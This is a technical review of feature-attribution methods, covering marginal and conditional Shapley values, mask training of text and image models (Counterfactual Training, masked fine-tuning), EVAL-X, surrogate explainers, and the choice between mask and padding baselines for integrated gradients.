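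| Removal function | v(∅) | v(A) | v(B) | v(A, B) | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent draws | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ideal mask token | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In every row the two values add up to v(A, B) − v(∅), a property called efficiency. Features that make equal contributions also get equal Shapley values, and a feature that never changes v gets zero. When v is the sum of two other functions, each feature's Shapley value is the sum of its values for those functions. No other scoring rule has all four properties.

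The last two rows differ only because A and B are related. If B matched A with probability r, B's value under the mask token would be (r − 0.5)/2. This is zero when the features are independent (r = 0.5) and 0.25, the same as A's value, when B is an exact copy of A (r = 1).

### Should an unused feature get credit?

The unmasked model ignores B, but conditional removal gives B two fifths of the credit. Researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Values based on independent draws are known as marginal, interventional or off-manifold, and values based on conditional removal are known as conditional, observational or on-manifold. The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, defined v as a conditional average but approximated it with independent draws.

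Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is the right quantity and that nobody should try to improve on it. Their example uses an exact copy, so the unused feature gets as much credit as the one the model uses. They treat the explanation as a causal question about the algorithm, whose inputs cause its output. Learning that B is 1 makes it more likely that A is 1, but typing a 1 into the field for B has no effect on A. To find out what the typed value does, they say, an analyst should draw the other inputs from their usual joint distribution, regardless of B.

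Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reach a similar conclusion from a rule they call Dummy, which gives no credit to a feature the model function doesn't use. Their example function squares y and ignores x. For a rare input with x = y = 5, the output is 25, and the average output is about 2.5. Conditional removal splits the difference equally between x and y, so x gets 11.25. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature it was required to ignore.

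This doesn't contradict the guarantee that a feature with no effect gets no credit, because the guarantee applies to v, not to f. In the small dataset, B has no effect on f, but it raises v from 0.5 to 0.9.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found the effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used three of ten measurements, yet conditional removal gave credit to the other seven. Part of this may come from how they estimated the averages: they searched the training data for records that match the input. If every value in a record is unique, the record matches only itself, and all its features get equal credit. A model trained with masks avoids this problem because it doesn't look up records, but the objection about x and y still applies.

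*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises the further problem that adding a duplicate feature changes the credit given to the others. Suppose the small dataset gains a third feature C that always equals B, while the model still returns A. Under conditional removal, A's value falls from 0.3 to 0.23, and B and C get 0.13 each. With nine identical features, including B, A's value falls to 0.14. The model is the same in each case, and independent draws would always give A 0.5. Attributions from a mask token can therefore depend on how finely the analyst divides the input, especially in images, where neighbouring patches carry much of the same information.

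Frye and colleagues defend conditional removal because independent draws combine parts of different records, which often produces out-of-distribution inputs. They also object to basing credit on the formula inside the model. If feature B is an exact copy of feature A, a model that returns A and one that returns B give the same answer on every real input. Independent draws give all the credit to A in the first model and to B in the second, while conditional removal explains both models the same way.

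This affects audits, as Frye and colleagues showed with data on about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for changing its output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people. With independent draws, the average importance of sex fell to zero in the new network, whereas conditional removal gave similar results for both networks.

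Frye and colleagues think the zero attribution for sex hides a bias. By Janzing and colleagues' standard it is correct, because switching the recorded sex no longer changes the output. The experiment can't show which reading is right, because Janzing and colleagues are concerned with direct use of the field, while Frye and colleagues are concerned with information that reaches the prediction through related features. An auditor may need to check both.

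In another experiment, Frye and colleagues built a dataset of 20 features that normally move together, with outliers in which the first five take the opposite value. A detector found every outlier. They counted an explanation as wrong if those five features didn't get the five highest attributions. Explanations based on independent draws were wrong about a quarter of the time at the lowest noise level and two thirds of the time at the highest, while those based on conditional removal were wrong far less often. Mixing records breaks the pattern among the features, so independent draws create new outliers during the calculation. The test somewhat favours conditional removal, because it defines the correct explanation by correlations in the data.

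Both sides may be answering legitimate but different questions. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the application. Someone refused a loan wants to know what would change the prediction of the lender's model. The researchers trained a linear model on loan records and set each applicant's features to their averages in order of importance. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when independent draws were used to rank the features.

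That outcome was guaranteed because the model is linear. Independent draws give feature i a value of βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ is its average. Setting the feature to its average lowers the output by exactly this amount. The result still shows that conditional credit can lead an applicant to change something the model ignores.

A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about any particular model. Chen and colleagues used the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a related group and drop the rest. Conditional removal ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than independent draws did, because it also assigned importance to the genes that Lasso had dropped.

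Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weight over related genes, gave similar results with independent draws. It took seconds to fit, while estimating the conditional values for the Lasso model took six hours. Credit for related features can therefore come from the model as well as from the removal function.

Papers still disagree about when to use independent draws and when to use conditional removal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends independent draws for debugging and causal reasoning, and conditional removal for measuring how well features predict under the observed data. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, warns that independent draws can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes the practical drawback of conditional removal,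 which is that its averages are hard to estimate. A good mask token largely removes that drawback, but conditional removal can still credit features the model doesn't use.

### What the credit means after mask training

For a model trained to predict labels from masked inputs, the 0.9 is the model's own output when A is hidden and B is 1. To produce it, the model had to learn that B predicts the label. B's credit of 0.2 therefore describes the model's behavior, at least on inputs where A is missing. If a clinic uses the model and a patient's record lacks A, the prediction will depend on B.

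On complete inputs, the same model can still ignore B. The training data includes cases where A = 1, B = 0 and the correct output is 1, so a well-trained model returns 1 when A = 1, whatever B is. Unlike Elastic Net, a flexible network doesn't have to divide its weight between the two features, because it can use A when A is visible and switch to B when the mask token replaces A. B's Shapley value of 0.2 is the average of its contributions in these two situations, 0 with A visible and 0.4 with A hidden. An analyst who sees only the average can't tell that the contributions differ.

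To test whether the model uses B directly, the analyst can keep A fixed and change B from 1 to 0. The test is sound in this dataset because one in ten inputs with A = 1 has B = 0. If B were an exact copy of A, the altered input would never occur in training, and the model's response to it would be as arbitrary as its response to an untrained baseline. The analyst then couldn't use masked training data to determine which of the two features the model uses on complete inputs.

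A surrogate's output should be interpreted more cautiously. When A is hidden, its output of 0.9 is an average of f's outputs over plausible values of A. The original f can't handle a missing A and may never have learned anything about B. In that case, B gets credit because it helps predict f's output, and the objection of Janzing and colleagues applies in full.

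## Training or fine-tuning a model to accept masked inputs

BERT and RoBERTa learn during pretraining to treat the mask token as an unknown word, but ordinary fine-tuning never uses the token, so it does nothing to preserve this ability. Fine-tuning barely changes the token's embedding, but it does change the layers that process the embedding, and the training loss does not penalize the model if those layers stop handling the token correctly. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) think it likely that models forget the mask token in this way.

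The evidence for forgetting is indirect. Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned some RoBERTa models on complete texts only, but used masked texts to choose the best number of epochs, or passes through the training data. These models often handled masked inputs well. One possible explanation is that the ability lasts through the early epochs and then fades.

Even if fine-tuning preserved BERT's ability to handle mask tokens, the model would be poorly prepared for removal tests, which may hide nearly all the tokens, because its pretraining hid at most 15% at a time. Mask training addresses both the loss of this ability and the difference in masking rates by including masked examples when the model is trained for its task.

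### The procedure

The developer makes a choice at each of six steps:

1. Choose the unit to mask. It should match the unit that the explanation will score, such as a token, an image patch or a table column. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, divide each image into 196 patches and hide whole patches. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, hide single pixels in small images of handwritten digits, but larger blocks in chest X-rays. Some parts of an input can always stay visible. In question answering, Hase and colleagues never remove the question, because it tells the model how to process the passage.
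2. Choose how to mark a unit as missing. A mask symbol works with any type of network, while attention masking only works in transformers.
3. Choose the masking rate, and pick the units to hide at random.
4. Choose the share of clean examples in each batch, the group of examples that the model processes between two updates of its weights. Half is the usual choice. When Madsen and colleagues masked every example, accuracy on complete texts fell and training often became unstable.
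5. Choose the target. A model that will be deployed trains on the labels, while a surrogate trains on the outputs of the model it imitates. A masked example keeps its target even if the hidden word would have changed it, so "The film was (mask token) good" stays "negative" if the missing word was "not", and the model learns how often each label goes with the visible words.
6. Choose when to stop. Madsen and colleagues recommend two copies of the validation data, one clean and one masked, and keep the epoch that does best on both together. In their tests, the type of validation data made little difference once half of each batch was masked.

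The masking rate needs the most thought because it determines which removals the model is trained on. Occlusion hides one feature at a time, while computing a sufficiency score may hide 95% of them. The table gives the probability that a masked training example hides exactly one of 24 features, as occlusion would.

| Study | How it draws the masks | Chance of hiding exactly one feature out of 24 |
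|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Keep 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens | None |
| Jethani and colleagues | Hide each feature with probability 0.5 | About 1 in 700,000 |
| Madsen and colleagues | Draw a rate between 0 and 100%, then hide each token with that probability | 1 in 25 |
| Covert and colleagues | Draw the number of visible patches, with every number equally likely | 1 in 25 |

With the last two methods, every number of hidden features is equally likely. This suits Shapley values as well as occlusion, because the Shapley formula gives the same total weight to sets of every size. If each feature is instead hidden with a fixed probability of 0.5, almost every example has about half its features hidden. For an image of 196 patches, that nearly always means between 77 and 119 hidden patches.

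A model can still generalise to masking rates that were not used in training. Hase and colleagues train their models on complete texts and on texts with half or more of the tokens missing, so a text with one missing word falls between two cases that the training covers. Their comprehensiveness scores rely on this generalisation, because they use inputs that keep 50, 80, 90 or 95% of the tokens, and only the 50% rate occurs in training. If the analyst already knows which removals the explanation will need, including them in training is safer.

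### Counterfactual Training

In 2021, Hase and colleagues proposed this kind of training for text classifiers and called it Counterfactual Training. They double each batch by adding a masked copy of every example, with the same label. Each copy keeps 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens, with the share chosen at random.

The test of Counterfactual Training used ten BERT models for each of four removal functions (attention masking, the mask token, deletion and the zero vector), all trained on the sentence pairs of SNLI. Conditional removal was too slow to use in training. When random tokens were removed from the inputs in the same way for both, these models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary BERT models.

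This training also nearly eliminated the differences between removal functions. With 80% of the tokens removed, attention masking was still 2.23 points better than the zero vector, but most other gaps disappeared. Even a vector of zeros can therefore work as a mask symbol if the model learns its meaning during training. For models trained this way, the researchers recommend attention masking, the mask token or deletion.

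To measure these accuracies, the researchers removed ten random sets of tokens from each text and took the majority vote of the ten predictions. In their earlier comparison of ordinary models, they used only one set per text for conditional removal because it was so slow. The lack of a majority vote may therefore explain part of conditional removal's deficit of more than 10 points.

The cost on complete texts was small. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets:

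| Dataset | Ordinary training, accuracy in % | Counterfactual Training, accuracy in % |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 | 85.08 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 | 73.76 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 89.66 | 89.72 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 58.81 | 57.35 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 | 92.43 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 68.96 | 67.76 |

Each figure comes from the best of ten training runs, and the confidence intervals overlap on every dataset. But accuracy fell on five of the six, so training with masked inputs probably does reduce it slightly. The training need not take longer. In the robustness tests, the researchers used 10 epochs instead of 20 because each batch held twice as many examples.

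### Why explanation scores got worse

Counterfactual Training often made explanations look worse on the standard measures. Hase and colleagues show this most simply with random search, which tries many random sets of tokens and keeps the one with the best score. With a budget of 1,000 runs of the model per explanation, they obtained these scores, in percentage points:

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Counterfactual Training |
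|---|---|---|
| SNLI, sufficiency (lower is better) | −1.54 | 15.38 |
| SNLI, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ, sufficiency (lower is better) | −0.58 | −2.51 |
| BoolQ, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 55.78 | 31.62 |

The −1.54 means that ordinary models were on average slightly more confident with a few selected tokens than with the full pair of sentences. An SNLI pair has about 25 tokens, and the smallest explanations kept only two. Two tokens are seldom enough to tell how two sentences are related, so a model that correctly accounted for the missing tokens should usually have been less confident.

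Hase and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary model's outputs are erratic when most of a text's tokens are missing, and some happen to have confidence close to 0 or 1. A search through hundreds of sets finds those that produce such outputs and returns them as good explanations. After Counterfactual Training, fewer sets produce extreme confidence, and sufficiency rises to 15.38.

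For this reason, the researchers don't count the mask-trained model's worse scores as a defect. They argue against preferring an ordinary model because it seems easier to explain, since its good scores partly reflect behavior that nobody trained into it. The only reason they see for choosing between the two is that explanations of the mask-trained model depend more on what it learned from data and less on its random seed.

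The argument is reasonable, but the scores don't prove it. The scores in the two columns come from different models, and the mask-trained one may need more words to reach its predictions even on complete texts. The scores also didn't all get worse, since sufficiency improved slightly on BoolQ and integrated gradients improved on both measures on SNLI. A direct test would check whether models that differ only in their seed give more similar explanations after mask training. Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the seed's influence disappears, and they leave measuring how much remains to future work.

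### Masked fine-tuning

In 2024, Madsen and colleagues extended the idea to every masking rate from 0 to 100%. Their method, masked fine-tuning, leaves half of each batch clean. For every example in the other half, it draws a new rate and masks that share of the tokens at random. Each batch includes both kinds of example because switching between clean and masked batches can make training oscillate.

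The researchers tested the method with the base and large versions of RoBERTa on 16 datasets, with five runs each. The tasks included sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection, question answering and diagnosis from hospital notes. Average accuracy across the datasets did not fall on complete texts. It rose on some tasks, which the researchers attributed to regularisation, because a model trained with some words hidden is less likely to memorise its training examples.

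That average excludes training runs that failed to converge. These failures occurred with the large model on two of the bAbI tasks, which consist of questions about short artificial stories. In the worst case, three of the five runs were unstable. The researchers used standard settings not designed for artificial data, and they expect better settings to solve the problem. Until someone confirms this, a developer should compare several runs before relying on one.

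Models needed about twice as many epochs as with ordinary fine-tuning, though this varied between datasets. This is roughly what one would expect, because half of each batch is masked and two epochs therefore contain as many clean examples as one ordinary epoch. Counterfactual Training requires a similar amount of computation per clean example but uses larger batches instead of more epochs.

Both methods started from models with a pretrained mask token. The models behind most chatbots learn to predict the next token and usually have no mask token. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding one by masking random input tokens during further pretraining, but leave this to future work.

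Results for images suggest that a pretrained mask token isn't essential. Covert and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers with hidden patches set to zero, which amounts to using a fixed mask token. On three image datasets, this worked about as well as fine-tuning with attention masking. Without mask training, most removal functions did reasonably well when less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but predictions moved further from the full-image predictions as more patches were removed.

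This test somewhat favours the fine-tuned models. It measured how far a model's predictions on partial images were from the original predictions on full images, which is the same distance the models were fine-tuned to reduce. Results for accuracy, which the fine-tuning didn't target directly, were similar.

### Faithfulness scores after masked fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues also asked which attribution methods are most faithful for a model that accepts masks. They masked the 10% of tokens that a method ranked highest, recomputed the attributions on the masked text, and masked another 10%, repeating this until every token was masked. The method's score is the average difference between the model's accuracy at each stage and its accuracy after masking random tokens. A higher score means the method found tokens that mattered more.

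These results are for the base model on SST-2 film reviews, in points of accuracy. A signed ranking starts with the tokens that most support the correct label, while an unsigned ranking starts with those that have the largest effect in either direction.

| Attribution method | Signed ranking | Unsigned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | |
| Occlusion of single tokens (leave-one-out) | 51.6 | 16.6 |
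| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Gradient | | 12.2 |
| Input times gradient | −3.7 | 7.1 |

Beam search looks for the order of masking that lowers the model's confidence fastest. At each stage, it tries every remaining token as the next one to mask and keeps the ten best partial orders. The number of model runs grows with the square of the text's length, which made the search infeasible on four datasets with long texts. Because it keeps only ten candidates, it can also miss the best order. On BoolQ, it scored 21.2, compared with 26.3 for occlusion.

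The researchers conclude that masking-based methods are consistently the most faithful. The table supports this for SST-2, but much of the difference comes from using signed rankings. Occlusion beats the plain gradient by 39.4 points when it uses a signed ranking, but by only 4.4 when both rankings are unsigned. A signed ranking can remove all the support for the correct label and leave the words that support the other label, which pushes accuracy below chance.

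The lead disappeared on some other datasets. For diagnosing anemia from hospital notes, the gradient scored 23.8 and unsigned occlusion 18.9. On one bAbI task, signed integrated gradients scored 40.3 and signed occlusion 40.2. Integrated gradients was at a disadvantage throughout because it used a zero vector as its baseline, and the masked fine-tuning had not taught the model to treat zeros as missing words.

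A more basic problem is that the test is circular. Occlusion ranks tokens by masking them, the test scores the ranking by masking them too, and beam search optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Both methods should therefore do well even if masking were a poor way to study what the model does with complete texts. The test favours methods that use its own removal function, as with the fixed baselines that Picard and colleagues compared.

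The scores are still useful to an analyst who wants to know which words the model depends on most. Measuring the effect of masking is the right test for that, and the scores show that occlusion predicts this effect well on SST-2. They don't establish that masking defines importance better than another method would. A fairer comparison would be to train a model to accept two removal functions, then use one to compute the attributions and the other to test them.

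The results also don't show that masked fine-tuning made the attributions more faithful. Showing that would require the same scores from models without mask training. Madsen and colleagues didn't compute them because masked texts are out-of-distribution for such models, which would make the test invalid. They instead compare their results with an earlier test that retrains the model after each round of masking. As a percentage of the score of an ideal unsigned ranking, the gradient scored 40.4% on SST-2, compared with 26.1% in the earlier test. But the two figures come from different models and procedures, and the researchers call the comparison imperfect.

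### Why the masks must be random

Random masks used in training do not match masks based on explanations, which remove the tokens rated important. Hase and colleagues tried to reduce this mismatch by training on real explanations in the last epoch. Doing so throughout training could require up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model, and the explanations may change every time the weights do. After the last epoch, scores sometimes resembled those of ordinary models, which suggests that the models had become less robust than those trained with random masks.

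Even if training on masks from an explanation method took little compute, the masks would no longer be independent of the inputs, so their pattern could reveal the label. Jethani and colleagues show how severe this problem can be in methods that jointly train a selector network, which chooses the features to keep, and a predictor network, which classifies the input from those features alone.

L2X, one such method, reached 96.0% accuracy on images of handwritten digits when its predictor received only one pixel of each image. One pixel isn't enough to identify a digit, but the selector classified the digit from the full image and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it kept. The selected pixel therefore doesn't show what makes the digit a 3 or an 8.

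To detect this, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate classifier that trains on labels and sees each feature with probability 0.5, regardless of the input. Since the masks in its training are random, it can't learn a code from them. The researchers then gave it the features that each method had selected:

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor, in % | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same features, in % |
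|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The 11.4% for L2X is about what a classifier would get by always guessing the most common digit. REAL-X, the researchers' own method, trains its predictor on random masks, which prevents the selector from signaling the answer through its choice of features. Two radiologists who compared explanations for 50 chest X-rays also preferred REAL-X, giving it an average rank of 1.08 among four methods.

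The same thing can happen with tabular data. Jethani and colleagues generated data with eleven columns, in which the last column determined which of the others affected the label. L2X and INVASE often left the last column out of their explanations, although it mattered for every record. The predictor could infer the relevant information about that column from which other columns the selector had kept. REAL-X included the last column every time.

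EVAL-X's masking rate creates a weakness. Nearly every training example shows between 350 and 434 of a digit image's 784 pixels, so an image with one visible pixel is far outside that range. The conclusion about L2X is still sound, since no classifier could recognise digits from one ordinary pixel, but less extreme scores could partly reflect unfamiliar masking rates. The researchers found that EVAL-X performed similarly to separate models trained for each set of features.

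### Which model the explanation describes

Hase and colleagues object that EVAL-X isn't the model whose predictions people want explained. It may use features differently from that model, so a good score on EVAL-X doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the deployed model. They prefer to train the deployed model itself with masks.

The small dataset from the previous section, in which feature B matches feature A 90% of the time and the label equals A, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the deployed model is faulty and returns B. To explain its output on the input A = B = 1, an analyst could use an ideal evaluator trained on labels or an ideal surrogate trained on the model's outputs. With nothing hidden, both give 1. Their other outputs differ:

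| Model that processes the masked inputs | Output with A hidden | Output with B hidden | Occlusion score of A | Occlusion score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator trained on labels | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Surrogate trained on the deployed model's outputs | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

The evaluator credits A because A determines the label, while the surrogate credits B, the feature that the deployed model uses. An analyst looking for faults in the model would find its reliance on B with the surrogate but miss it with the evaluator. A scientist more interested in the data than the model might prefer the evaluator.

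Training the deployed model with masks wouldn't reveal the fault either. If the target is the label, further training teaches the model to return A, which corrects the mistake the analyst was trying to find. An explanation of the new model is then accurate only for that model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires developers to think about explanations before they deploy a model.

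For a model that is already in use, a surrogate is the better choice. Covert and colleagues trained one for vision transformers by fine-tuning a copy of the original classifier. The copy learned to reproduce the original's predictions on full images while seeing only random sets of patches, with the rest hidden by attention masking. They used this surrogate to compute Shapley values for the patches.

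With 196 patches, even an approximate calculation is slow. A common sampling method, KernelSHAP, needed more than 100,000 runs of the model per image before its results settled. The researchers therefore trained another vision transformer, the explainer, to output the Shapley values of all patches at once. Nobody knows the correct values in advance, so the training relies on the surrogate's outputs. For a random set S of visible patches, the explainer minimises

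$$\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

where v(S) is the surrogate's output for the class in question when it sees only the patches in S, and φᵢ is the explainer's score for patch i. The scores of the visible patches should thus add up to the change in output that those patches cause. They usually can't do so exactly for every set, because patches interact. If the sets are drawn with suitable probabilities and the scores of all patches must add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all patches, the best compromise is the Shapley values. After training, one run of the explainer was as accurate as KernelSHAP with about 120,000 runs of the model.

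On ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the explainer's area under the deletion curve was 0.691 (lower is better), compared with 0.779 for the best competing method. Occluding single patches scored 0.917, only slightly better than the 0.951 of a random ranking. On X-rays of bones and joints, the explainer scored 0.307 and the best competing method 0.537.

Occlusion did much worse here than in the text experiments, probably because neighbouring patches in a photograph can substitute for each other, as features A and B can.

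The surrogate both supplied the explainer's training signal and processed the altered images in the deletion test, so this comparison has some of the circularity found in the text experiments. Covert and colleagues partly address this by repeating a removal test on ImageNette with a separate evaluator trained on partial images, similar to EVAL-X, and their explainer still did best. When they instead retrained a classifier on the altered images, several other methods were better than the explainer at finding important patches. They suspect that the positions of the deleted patches revealed the object's shape. When they retrained without positional information, the explainer again did best, at least while few patches were missing.

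A surrogate can introduce error because it may not match the original model, and an explainer can introduce more. Analysts can partly check the surrogate by comparing its outputs with the original model's on complete inputs, where the two should be the same. Agreement doesn't guarantee correct outputs on masked inputs, but clear disagreement means the attributions describe a different model.

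## Mask tokens from pretraining, and integrated gradients computed from them

Some language models learn during pretraining to treat a mask token as a gap, without later mask training. How well they handle it depends on the training objective and how many gaps each training input contained. An analyst can use such a token for occlusion or as the starting point for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients has a problem that occlusion doesn't, because most points on its path from the mask token to the real input are neither words nor mask tokens.

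### Masked, diffusion and autoregressive models

Masked language models such as BERT learn to fill a few gaps in mostly complete text. BERT's training masks at most 15% of tokens, so a 25-token text typically has about three gaps. A text of that length with 20 gaps is far outside the range the model was trained on.

Masked diffusion language models train on the whole range. For each text, the training software draws a noise level t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with the mask token with probability t. The model then predicts the original tokens. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the training objective as

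$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x,\,x_t}\Big[\frac{1}{|M(x_t)|}\sum_{i\in M(x_t)} -\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x_t)\Big]$$

Here x_t is the text after masking, M(x_t) is the set of masked positions, and p_θ(xⁱ | x_t) is the probability the model gives to the original token at position i. The sum is the cross-entropy loss over masked positions only. Dividing by the number of masked positions keeps heavily masked texts from dominating the average. If t is uniform, every number of masked tokens is equally likely, as in masked fine-tuning. An ideal model would output the distribution of each missing token given the visible ones.

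A diffusion model also needs the mask token after training, because it generates text by filling in masks. It starts with a block of mask tokens, predicts a token for each one, keeps the prediction it is most confident in, and repeats until the block is full.

Autoregressive models, the type behind most chatbots, are trained to predict each token from the ones before it. This objective doesn't hide any earlier tokens, so the model never has to learn how to handle a missing one. For GPT-2, which has no mask token, Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, recommends the padding token as a baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suggest either padding or a vector of zeros for GPT models. But the model hasn't learned to treat either of these as a missing word.

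The 2024 paper on masked fine-tuning suggests adding a mask token through further pretraining but doesn't test this. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) instead has chat models classify texts in which the marker [REDACTED] replaces the important words, and explains the marker in the prompt. This needs no training because it relies on the models' general ability to follow instructions. But people redact names and secrets, not random words, so a model may have learned to associate the marker with legal files or sensitive content. The marker could then affect the output through its own meaning, as a zero does when it stands for a missing blood sugar reading.

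### How integrated gradients works

Occlusion removes a feature in one step, whereas integrated gradients moves the input gradually from the baseline x′ to the real input x and records how strongly the output responds to each feature on the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The score of feature i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

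where F is the model's output and α is the share of the path already covered. In a text model, each xᵢ is one of the several hundred numbers in a token's embedding, and the score of a word is the sum over all its numbers. The scores of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

Computers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient over a few points. Take the function F(a, b) = a²b, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The gradient is 2ab for a and a² for b. With two steps, at the halfway point and at the end of the path, the calculation is:

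| Point on the path | Gradient for a | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Average, which is the estimated score | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Exact score | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The estimated scores add up to 1.875, but F rises by only 1 between the baseline and the input. Completeness requires the two to be equal, so comparing them is a simple check on the approximation. Taking the two points at 0.25 and 0.75 instead gives scores of 0.625 and 0.3125, which add up to 0.94. With the original placement of points, fifty steps give a total of 1.03.

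Completeness holds for every baseline, so a small error in the total shows that the approximation is accurate but not whether the baseline was a good choice.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline at which the model's output is near zero, and recommend the zero embedding for text. If F(x′) is close to zero, the scores add up to roughly F(x), so an analyst can treat them as a breakdown of the whole prediction. However, a near-zero output doesn't establish that the model processes the baseline as missing information.

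### The mask token against the padding token

Sinha Roy and Kundu used the near-zero criterion to argue for the mask token. They fed a model inputs that consisted entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding tokens:

| Model output for | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens only | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens only | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

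The mask token is much closer to zero than the other baseline at 25 or more tokens, but the two are about equally far from zero at a single token. Some of the values exceed 1, so they can't be probabilities. If they are logits for one class, a zero also means little without the logit for the other class, since only the difference between the two logits affects the prediction.

Near-zero output is neither necessary nor sufficient for an input to be in-distribution. If 80% of the reviews in a training set are positive, an ideal mask-trained classifier should give a fully masked review a 0.8 probability of being positive, or log-odds of 1.39, so the criterion would reject a correct baseline. A classifier that never saw masks during training could output zero for them by accident.

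Enguehard prefers the mask token to the padding token. He argues that the padding embedding is untrained, so it could be close to some words and far from others, whereas the mask embedding has been trained to stand in for any word. Sinha Roy and Kundu also prefer the mask token, but they suggest that training may have updated the padding embedding and so moved the model's output away from zero.

Comparing a model's padding vector before and after training would show whether training changed it. Even if it did, the model has had little opportunity to learn what a padding token means between two words, because padding normally comes after the end of a text, where models usually skip it.

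Enguehard tested both baselines on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using three sets of film reviews. He also introduced sequential integrated gradients, which moves one word at a time from the mask embedding to its real embedding and leaves the other words intact. Ordinary integrated gradients moves every word away from the baseline at the same time, so the intermediate texts may have little to do with the original.

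The table gives comprehensiveness for BERT, measured on the top 20% of words. Higher is better.

| Dataset | Ordinary, padding | Ordinary, mask | Sequential, padding | Sequential, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| IMDB | 0.117 | 0.302 | 0.352 | 0.364 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.201 | 0.307 | 0.360 | 0.390 |

The mask token improved ordinary integrated gradients on all nine combinations of model and dataset, for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The sequential variant was less sensitive to the baseline. With the mask token, its comprehensiveness improved on six combinations and fell on three. The difference was still large for RoBERTa on IMDB, where comprehensiveness was 0.404 with the mask token and 0.291 with padding. When both methods used the mask token, the sequential variant outperformed the ordinary one on seven of the nine combinations.

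Enguehard also reports log-odds, the change in the logarithm of the predicted class's probability after removal, but these scores aren't comparable between the two baselines. Gradient times input uses no baseline, so its scores should be the same in both sets of results. On Rotten Tomatoes, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency match, but its log-odds for BERT are −0.806 in the padding results and −0.438 in the mask results. The log-odds probably differ because that test replaced words with whichever baseline token was being tested.

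The other two measures appear to use the same removal function throughout. Enguehard describes the test as masking the words, and if this means replacing them with the mask token, the test would favour attributions that start from the mask token. The classifiers were also fine-tuned without masks, so the results support the mask token over padding for ordinary fine-tuned models but don't show how either would perform after mask training.

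### The sequential variant is occlusion

Completeness has a surprising consequence for sequential integrated gradients. Write x̄ⁱ for the text with only word i masked, and let j run over the numbers in that word's embedding. Enguehard shows that

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar x^{\,i})$$

The right-hand side is the occlusion score of word i with the mask token as the baseline. If the integral is exact, the two methods rank the words identically, because Enguehard's final step only divides all the scores by the same number. Any difference in ranking comes from approximation error.

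Occlusion also takes much less computation. Explaining a 25-word review takes 26 runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each masked word. The sequential variant takes 250 gradient calculations with ten steps per word and 1,250 with fifty. Enguehard needed about five days on one graphics processor to explain BERT's predictions on 2,000 IMDB reviews. Using ten steps instead of fifty reduced comprehensiveness for BERT on SST-2 from 0.392 to 0.373, which was still better than the 0.352 of ordinary integrated gradients with 250 steps.

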